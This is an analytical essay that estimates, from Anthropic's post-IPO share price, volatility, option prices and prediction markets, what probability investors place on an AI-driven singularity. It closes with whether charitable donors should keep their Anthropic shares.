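All five rows fit the price equally well, because the price gives only one equation for three unknowns: the probability, the capture share and the state weight m. A capture share of 10% with m = 1 gives the same answer as full capture with m = 0.1, since the payout is worth $10 trillion to investors in both cases.

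The capture share and m probably rise and fall together, so the first row (concentrated gains) and the last (shared gains) deserve the most attention. Investors could also, for example, assign a 0.03% chance to the concentrated outcome and a 25% chance to the shared one, and still pay about $1.75 trillion.

An outside estimate of the probability of a singularity would remove one of the unknowns. If investors agreed with a forecaster who put it at 20%, the $250 billion would imply that they valued the payout at $2.75 trillion, less than twice the value of the ordinary business. Anyone who thinks investors share the forecaster's view would then have to explain why they expect so little from a singularity.

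The exact size of the payout matters less when it is very large. *The Average of Zero and Infinity is* (The Blind Squirrel, 2026) takes its title from a venture capitalists' saying that this average is infinity, but replaces infinity with a deliberately extravagant $120 trillion, about one year of world output. Using that figure for X lowers the implied probability in the second row from 0.25% to 0.21%.

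An error in V changes the implied probability much more. With full capture and m = 1, Damodaran's $1.48 trillion gives an implied probability of 0.27%. *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the research firm New Constructs thinks Anthropic may be worth as little as $144 billion. Using that value gives 1.6%. The top of Damodaran's range gives a negative probability. PitchBook estimates that if Anthropic's gross margin dropped below 35%, from about 44% in the second quarter, its fair value would fall by 70% to 81%. A modest disagreement about computing costs can therefore change V by several times the $250 billion that the calculation attributes to a singularity.

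The result also depends heavily on the number of shares assumed. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that news reports turned a single range of offer prices into values from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion. An analyst who used one share count for V and another for the price could create or erase the whole remainder.

A singularity is also hard to keep out of V. A forecast of $1 trillion in revenue already depends on AI doing much of the work that companies now pay people to do. The Blind Squirrel quotes a February interview in which Dario Amodei said that AI equal to a "country of geniuses" could be one to two years away, with trillions of dollars in revenue some years later. Investors who believe this may count part of a singularity as ordinary business, and the remainder would then understate how much they are paying for the singularity.

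### Comparing different assets

A singularity would affect some assets very differently from others, so comparing their prices can reveal more than looking at any single price. In *The AI Trade Deconstructed* (2026), Damodaran divides AI companies into three groups. Builders pay for data centres, suppliers sell the builders chips and power, and product firms such as Anthropic lease the computing capacity. He argues that all three gain if AI succeeds, but that their interests are now diverging and investors may have begun to treat them differently.

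The next table applies the pricing rule to a laboratory, a chip maker, an office temp agency and a long-term inflation-protected government bond. In the middle two rows, investors raise their estimate of the chance of a singularity from 1% to 5%. In the last row, the chance of extinction rises from 1% to 5%. The laboratory has an ordinary value of $1.5 trillion. If a singularity happens, it would pay its shareholders $20 trillion, the chip maker would be worth five times its ordinary value, the agency would be worthless, and the government would pay the bond in full.

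| What investors come to expect | Laboratory | Chip maker | Staffing agency | Long-term real bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial success | Up | Up | Down | Little change |
| A singularity with shared gains (m = 0.5) | +21% | +6% | −4% | −2% |
| A singularity that makes most investors poorer (m = 2) | +82% | +33% | −4% | +4% |
| Extinction | −4% | −4% | −4% | −4% |

The three companies' shares move in the same directions in each of the first three rows, so they alone can't distinguish a singularity from a good product. The bond can in principle, but a 2% fall in the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years raises its yield by less than 0.1 percentage points. The American 10-year real rate moved several times that much in the first half of 2026, apparently for ordinary reasons. Borrowing to build data centres also pushes real rates up, which makes an ordinary boom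 look like a singularity with shared gains.

Only large market moves would be convincing. If laboratories' shares soared while real interest rates for the 2040s and 2050s climbed by several percentage points, and neither government borrowing nor central banks could explain it, investors would probably be expecting very rapid growth. If long-term inflation-linked bonds instead became much more expensive as the shares soared, investors might expect AI to enrich its owners and impoverish others. A recession could also raise bond prices, but it would usually hurt the laboratories.

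Comparing companies that sell office work with companies that buy it offers another clue. Ordinary success should hurt staffing agencies and help banks and insurers, which could spend less on salaries. A singularity that displaced most human labour would probably hurt banks too, because many of their borrowers would lose the income they use to repay their loans. University bonds might also fall, since universities rely on students who expect a degree to lead to a well-paid job.

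Chip companies provide a similar comparison. Nvidia designs chips and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them, so both gain when customers want more computing. If AI learned to design chips as well as Nvidia's engineers do, Nvidia could lose its advantage while TSMC's factories remained scarce. Nvidia's shares would then fall as TSMC's rose. But the same thing would happen if Google or Amazon designed a better chip.

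Forced sales can distort these comparisons. In July 2026, for example, traders who expected the Situational Awareness fund to sell helped push chip shares down and software shares up. Someone comparing the two could easily have mistaken this for a loss of faith in AI.

Laboratory shares are currently expensive, and real rates are high but not extreme. This fits ordinary commercial success, perhaps with a small chance of something larger. It is evidence against a widespread belief in a singularity with shared gains, but weaker evidence against a widespread belief in one with concentrated gains.

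### Prediction markets on AGI

A prediction market seems to offer a more direct answer. Traders buy a contract that pays $1 if a stated event happens, so a price of 20 cents suggests a probability of about 20%. Such markets work well for elections, which attract a lot of money and end on a known date.

Prediction markets on AGI have attracted very little money. Polymarket, one of the largest exchanges, has had only $5,000 to $8,000 available to trade in its contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2027. One enthusiast could move the price in a market that small, and a well-informed researcher might earn too little to justify the effort. An announcement is also a poor proxy for a singularity, because OpenAI could announce AGI for commercial reasons or build it without announcing it.

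Contracts with distant dates can also overstate the odds of an event, because betting against it ties up money for years. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives within ten years, and it trades at 5 cents. Someone who is certain that AGI won't arrive can bet against it by putting up 95 cents and collecting $1 at the end, a return of about 0.5% a year. If a government bond pays 5% a year, betting against AGI beats the bond only when the contract costs more than about 39 cents. A contract on an impossible event could therefore trade well above zero for years. Some exchanges reduce this problem by paying interest on the money that traders put up.

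The difficulty of collecting a useful payout after a singularity lowers the price instead. If traders think a singularity has a 20% chance but would value money after it only a tenth as much as otherwise, the contract is worth about 2.4 cents per dollar of payout, and less if they doubt the exchange would survive to pay them. A contract on a milder event, such as an AI system passing a particular test, avoids most of this difficulty, but its price reveals less about a singularity.

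Two people can still bet on the end of the world if the optimist pays first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. Caplan would then have earned about 5.5% a year above inflation, and Yudkowsky can use the money in the meantime. The bet is in effect a loan, so it works only when the lender trusts the borrower to repay, and few people would lend a stranger a large sum on those terms.

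Forecasters on sites such as Metaculus don't bet on their predictions, so neither distortion affects their forecasts. These sites can supply the outside estimate of p that a share price lacks, though forecasters lose nothing if they are careless. The sites' questions also tend to be about what AI can do, and a system could pass every test without bringing about a singularity.

### What investors are paying for

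A reverse valuation is useful even if the market is badly wrong, because it shows what investors are paying for. Buyers at the first-day price were paying for growth of about 32% a year over a decade, so another year of such growth should not surprise them. Revenue of $195 billion for 2028 would only meet Anthropic's own forecast, and $150 billion would probably disappoint investors even though it would be more than double the current yearly rate.

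Investors would learn more from news about the assumptions that are hardest to check today. If Anthropic still earned a 27.5% margin after several rivals matched Claude, one of Phalippou's main objections would look much weaker. A court ruling on what the government owes shareholders when it takes over a company would change the capture share even if the technology didn't advance.

The same reasoning can estimate how much news about a singularity should move the price, without separating p, the capture share and m. If investors are paying $250 billion for the chance of a singularity, news that doubles its probability should add another $250 billion, or about 14% of the first-day price, as long as V stays the same. This holds for every row of the table of implied probabilities, because the $250 billion is the same in each. If V is only $0.8 trillion, investors are paying $950 billion for that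 chance, and the same news should raise the price by 54%.

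## Estimating how much surprise remains

In the worked example, the $250 billion that investors pay for the chance of a singularity could reflect a tiny chance of an enormous payoff or a good chance of a modest one. A single price can't distinguish these beliefs, but price movements can help, because the price would respond very differently to news in the two cases.

### Why a rational forecast has no predictable direction

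If a forecaster gives a singularity a 10% chance today but is sure that next month's evidence will raise her estimate to 20%, she should raise it now, because she already has reason to believe the higher figure. A rational forecast equals the average of the forecasts she might hold later, weighted by their probabilities. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

Only the average expected estimate has to stay the same, so one direction can be much more likely than the other. Someone whose estimate is 0.25% might see a one-in-four chance that new evidence will raise it to 1% and a three-in-four chance that it will reduce it to zero. With X = $100 trillion and m = 1, the good news would raise the company's value by about 42%, from $1.75 trillion to $2.49 trillion, and the bad news would lower it by 14%, to its ordinary value. The fall is three times as likely as the rise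 but a third of the size, so the expected change is zero.

The probability that an event will happen by a deadline tends to fall as time passes without it. If a singularity has a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, spread evenly over the period, the chance that it arrives by the deadline drops to about 5% after five uneventful years. The possibility of a sudden jump in the probability balances this slow decline.

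Share prices drift slightly upward because investors require a return. At 10% a year, this drift is about 0.04% per trading day, and the argument applies to the movement that remains after subtracting it.

### How far a forecast should move

Although nobody can predict the direction of a rational forecast, its expected amount of movement follows from simple algebra. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, define the uncertainty of a forecast p as p(1 − p). This is largest at 50% and falls to zero when the forecaster is certain either way. They measure movement by squaring each change in the forecast and adding up the squares. For a rational forecaster,

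expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty

If the forecaster eventually learns the answer, uncertainty falls to zero, so the expected movement over the whole period equals the starting value of p(1 − p).

Their example is a forecast that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. It starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to zero, which adds (0.25)² = 1/16 of movement. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or zero, for a total of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

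To see why this always works, take one change in the forecast, from p to q. The movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The forecaster already knows p, and the average value of q is p, so the right-hand side averages zero. This holds whether the evidence arrives all at once or in many small pieces.

If a forecaster keeps changing her mind without becoming more certain, she is probably making a mistake. Overreaction to new evidence and base-rate neglect (giving too little weight to earlier beliefs) make beliefs move too much. Underreaction and confirmation bias make them move too little. Augenblick and Rabin model confirmation bias as giving too much weight to earlier beliefs, which leaves people overconfident after changing their minds very little.

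The test needs a lot of data. A forecaster whose estimate swings between 5% and 15% every month adds 0.01 of movement each time, or 0.12 in a year. A rational forecaster who starts at 5% should expect only 0.0475 in total, however long the question stays open. But a rational forecaster could still have up to a 40% chance of reaching 0.12, so one year of swings proves little. Eight years of swings would bring that limit below 5%. A single forecast that hardly moves can never fail the test, because the forecaster may not have received any important news.

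Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. People who revised too much on one question tended to do so on others, which suggests a stable habit. But in sports markets on Betfair, a large betting exchange, price movement roughly matched the fall in uncertainty after the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

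Sports markets may make investors' forecasts of a singularity look more reliable than they are, because bettors can learn from the results of thousands of matches, while people forecasting a singularity get no such practice. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in experiments and in betting and financial markets. If AI investors do the same, share prices would move too much on routine product news and too little on a decisive sign that a singularity was coming.

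### From beliefs to share prices

A probability always lies between zero and one, but a share price has no fixed range. Augenblick and Rabin show that the expected squared movement of a forecast equals the expected fall in the variance of the value being forecast. An observer who doesn't know how large the possible outcomes are therefore can't call any series of movements excessive. Repeated swings between 0.01 and 0.99 would be very strange if the final value had to be 0 or 1, but could be routine if it might be anything from −1,000 to 1,000.

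Large swings in Anthropic's price are therefore not evidence of irrationality by themselves. The shares rose 15% on 30 November, according to Baystreet.ca's *Anthropic’s Stock Surges After IPO Slump*. A rise that large would be surprising for a company whose value could only turn out somewhat higher or lower than expected, but it is much less surprising for one that might end up worth $100 trillion.

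The worked example supplies the missing scale. Each change in p moves the company's value by that change multiplied by (mX − V), so the total expected squared movement is

p(1 − p)(mX − V)²

With p = 0.25% and mX = $100 trillion, the standard deviation of the payout is about $5 trillion, or 280% of the first-day value. If the news arrives evenly over ten years, dividing by the square root of ten gives a yearly volatility of about 90%. But the same price also fits a 50% chance of a payout worth only $2 trillion to investors. The standard deviation is then 14% of the first-day value, and the yearly volatility is less than 5%.

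| Implied probability | Value of the payout to investors (mX) | Total expected movement | Yearly volatility over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | $400 trillion | 570% | 180% |
| 0.25% | $100 trillion | 280% | 90% |
| 1.4% | $20 trillion | 120% | 39% |
| 2.9% | $10 trillion | 82% | 26% |
| 50% | $2 trillion | 14% | 4.5% |

These figures apply to news that comes well before the event, while the economy is still ordinary. If a singularity arrived without warning, the share price would jump straight to X, though each dollar might then buy much less happiness than it does today. In the last row, where m is 0.1 and shareholders receive $20 trillion, the price would rise more than elevenfold rather than by 14%.

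Volatility thus provides a second equation. If R is what investors pay for the chance of a singularity and S is the total expected movement in dollars, then

mX − V = R + S² ÷ R

and p is R divided by the result. Suppose that Anthropic's volatility settles at 60% a year and that business news alone would produce 50%. If the two kinds of news are unrelated, their squares add, which leaves about 33% a year for news about a singularity. Over ten years this gives S = $1.84 trillion. With R = $250 billion, mX − V is about $13.7 trillion and p is 1.8%.

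The estimate of p is 1.3% if the ordinary business explains annual volatility of 45%, and 3.4% if it explains 55%, a far narrower range than the one in the table. But p still depends on V, which determines R. If V is $1 trillion instead of $1.5 trillion, p rises to 14%. The method also cannot separate the capture share from m.

Anthropic's first weeks of trading are a poor test. A 15% rise in one day is unusual even for a share with an annual volatility of 90%, which typically moves by 5.7% a day. But these weeks included a sell-off across technology companies and large purchases by index funds, and investors were still working out what the ordinary business was worth.

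In the version of the example where V stays at $1.5 trillion and the payout is worth $2 trillion to investors, no probability can justify a share price above about $111. But on 3 December the shares reached $123.18, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). Anyone who keeps the 50% estimate must therefore suppose that V or mX has risen, or that the price was too high.

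### Why past prices can hide a large surprise

The volatility of 90% a year is an average over all the ways the decade could go, and in most of them the stock price would move much less. At p = 0.25%, nearly all the expected squared movement comes from the one case in about 400 in which the singularity turns out to be coming. In the other cases, the company's value ends up 14% lower, at $1.5 trillion.

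The news might also arrive as a single jump. An observer would then probably see ten years with almost no volatility from this source, which is the peso problem applied to volatility rather than to average returns.

Gradual news helps less than one might expect. A rational forecast can't rise on average, so one that starts at 0.25% has at most a one-in-four chance of ever reaching 1% and at most a one-in-40 chance of ever reaching 10%. Even with thousands of small pieces of evidence, investors' estimate will most likely fluctuate a little and then decline.

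A long calm period therefore can't rule out the 0.25% case. High volatility is more informative because something has to cause it, but business news and noise traders are the first causes to consider.

### What option prices add

Option prices depend on expectations about future share prices, so they can include the risk of a jump that hasn't happened yet. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike, on or before a certain date. If the strike is $400, the option is worth $50 if the share ends at $450 and nothing if it ends below $400.

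In 1978 the economists Douglas Breeden and Robert Litzenberger showed how to extract probabilities from these prices. Suppose a call with a strike of $400 costs $6.00 and one with a strike of $410 costs $5.70. A trader who buys the first and sells the second spends 30 cents. She receives $10 if the share ends above $410, nothing if it ends below $400, and something in between otherwise. Ignoring interest, 30 cents is a fair price for a possible $10 if the chance of winning is about 3%. Repeating this for each pair of neighbouring strikes gives the chance of the share price ending in each range.

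The result is a risk-neutral probability, so it also reflects how much investors value money in those futures. A risk-neutral 3% corresponds to a real belief of about 5.8% if they value money half as much as usual, and about 1.5% if they value it twice as much. This distortion may be smaller for options than for shares, since an option can pay out on news of a coming singularity while money still has its ordinary uses.

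For example, in mid-2024, when Nvidia's shares cost about $124, the right to buy one until December 2026 cost about $15.00 at a strike of $275 and $14.50 at $280. The 50-cent difference, divided by the $5 gap between the strikes, implies a risk-neutral chance of about 10% that the share would end above roughly $278. If each price was off by up to 10 cents, the true figure could have been anywhere from 6% to 14%.

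Ordinary uncertainty can explain that 10% chance without a bet on transformative AI. A standard model in which the share has a volatility of 50% a year, with no special allowance for a singularity, gives almost exactly the same figure. The options also provided very little information about the chance of a tenfold rise, because the highest strike with usable prices was $280, only a little over twice the share price at the time.

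American exchanges including Cboe and Nasdaq introduced options on Anthropic on 23 November, according to *US venues to roll out Anthropic options* (Bulusu, 2026). A week later the broker IG launched daily options on the shares, according to Investment Week's *IG unveils ‘world’s first’ daily Anthropic options* (2026). Daily options help measure how much traders expect the price to move within a day, but they contain almost no information about a singularity in the 2030s.

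Two-year options would help more, but they would still miss most of the period that matters. In the 0.25% case, suppose the news would move the share price in a single jump, equally likely in any of the next ten years. The chance of a jump within two years is then 0.05%, and the jump would take the share price to about $5,500. This chance adds only half a cent to the difference between the prices of the $400 and $410 calls, which is too little to detect.

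But it adds about $2.60 to the price of the $400 call itself, and about $2.30 to a call with a strike of $1,000. A small chance of a huge payoff would therefore make calls unusually expensive even at very high strikes. To see this, an observer would need actively traded options with strikes many times the current share price, and exchanges have little reason to list them.

An option is also worth no more than its seller can pay, which was Shapley's objection to the St Petersburg game. One standard contract covers 100 shares, so after a jump to $5,500 the seller of a $400 call would owe more than $500,000. A seller who already owned the shares could hand them over. Many others would default, and the clearing house that guarantees the contracts might not have enough money to cover them. Buyers who foresaw this would pay less than $2.60 for the option, so option prices would understate the chance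 of a jump.

### What a disagreement with the price is worth

Someone who disagrees with the price can use the same arithmetic to work out what news would prove them right. They shouldn't expect their own forecast to drift, but if they think other investors are wrong, they should expect the market's forecast to drift towards theirs, though often surprisingly slowly.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a singularity at 1%, while the market's estimate is 0.25%. The forecaster and investors both know that researchers will soon test whether an AI system can improve itself without human help. They agree that the system has a 90% chance of passing if a singularity is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a pass would raise the market's estimate to 2.2% and a failure would lower it to 0.03%.

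| Result | Chance, according to the forecaster | Chance, according to the market | Change in the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 10.8% | 10.2% | +110% |
| Fail | 89.2% | 89.8% | −13% |

The forecaster believes the company is worth 42% more than its price, yet she expects an average gain of only about 0.7% from the test. The gain is small because she and the market nearly agree about the result of the test, even though their estimates of the chance of a singularity differ by a factor of four. Someone who puts the chance of a singularity at 10% expects a pass 18% of the time and an average gain of almost 10%.

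Anyone who thinks the market is wrong can therefore test that view on events where their predictions clearly differ from those of other investors. For example, someone who expects fast AI progress might predict that Anthropic's revenue will double again next year, while other investors expect it to grow by 50%. Next year's revenue will settle that disagreement, though it concerns ordinary success more than a singularity. Market reactions to new models are harder to use because economists still disagree about whether good news about AI should raise or lower bond yields.

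The forecaster's gain also depends on when other investors accept the 1% estimate. She would earn an extra 42% if they did so within a year, but less than an extra 4% a year if they took ten years.

### Whether donors should keep their Anthropic shares

Charitable donors face a practical version of this problem. Much of the money available for AI safety, and for other work meant to benefit the distant future, is in Anthropic shares. Many of the owners are founders, employees or early investors who plan to give most of that money away. Insiders may not sell for a period after a flotation, called the lock-up, and these owners have to decide how much to sell once it ends.

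Some people who have studied the question argue that donors should sell most of their Anthropic shares. They say that donors starting from cash would put only a small fraction into Anthropic. Their main reason is that donors could earn more elsewhere for the same risk, mostly by borrowing to invest. One estimate made before the flotation was that Anthropic's shares were three to five times as risky as a broad index fund. A donor willing to accept four times the index's risk could borrow $3 for every $1 of their own and buy $4 of index shares. Their return above the interest rate on the loan would be four times the index's, so Anthropic would have to match that to be worth holding on its own.

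This argument is correct on paper, but it leaves out the danger that ruined Situational Awareness's bet in July. With $4 of shares for every $1 of capital, a 25% fall wipes out the donor's capital. Borrowing less would be safer but would also reduce the advantage. Some donors also object to investing borrowed money in AI chipmakers, because they think it could speed up the technology whose risks they want to reduce.

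The other reason for selling applies even if donors can't find a better investment. If Anthropic does extremely well, all the donors who own its shares become rich together, so the best projects will already be funded and an extra dollar will do less good. In the worked example, a singularity raises the share price 57-fold. A group with 80% of its money in Anthropic would then have about 46 times as much as before. If the good done by an extra dollar falls in proportion to the group's wealth, that dollar would do about 2% as much good as it does today. For a group with 5% in Anthropic, it would do 26% as much.

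Donors therefore have their own state weight, which may be well below that of the investors who set the price. If so, they should sell to people who would benefit more from money in that future. Advocates of selling consider this reason only about a fifth as important as the first, though some of their collaborators disagree. This reason seems stronger than the first, because it holds even if the market prices every asset correctly and nobody borrows.

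Donors who want to keep their shares can reply that money may be unusually useful if Anthropic leads. They might get better access to its models and could pay for large amounts of safety research done by AI. But Anthropic would probably do some of that research itself, leaving less for donors to fund. These effects at least partly offset each other, and the share price is only a rough measure of whether Anthropic is leading, so they don't give a clear reason to hold or sell.

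The Kelly formula can be used to calculate how much a donor should hold in Anthropic, given how far the donor's probability estimate differs from the market's. It assumes that the value of an extra dollar halves when wealth doubles. In the worked example, a donor who agrees with the market's estimate of 0.25% should hold no more Anthropic than any other investor would, since the shares offer no extra return for their risk. A donor whose estimate is 1% should put about 5% of the money in Anthropic. To justify keeping 80% there, the donor's estimate would have to be about 12%, nearly fifty times the market's.

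The recommended holding also changes with the price. At $119.68 a share, the price EconoTimes reported on 3 December, the company is worth about $2.16 trillion. For a donor who still thinks V is $1.5 trillion and puts the chance of a singularity at 1%, the recommended holding drops from 5% to about 1%. If the donor puts the chance at 10%, it drops from 68% to 31%. Donors should sell less than this if they think business news has raised V since the flotation, and more if they need to spend the money before other investors are likely to agree with them.
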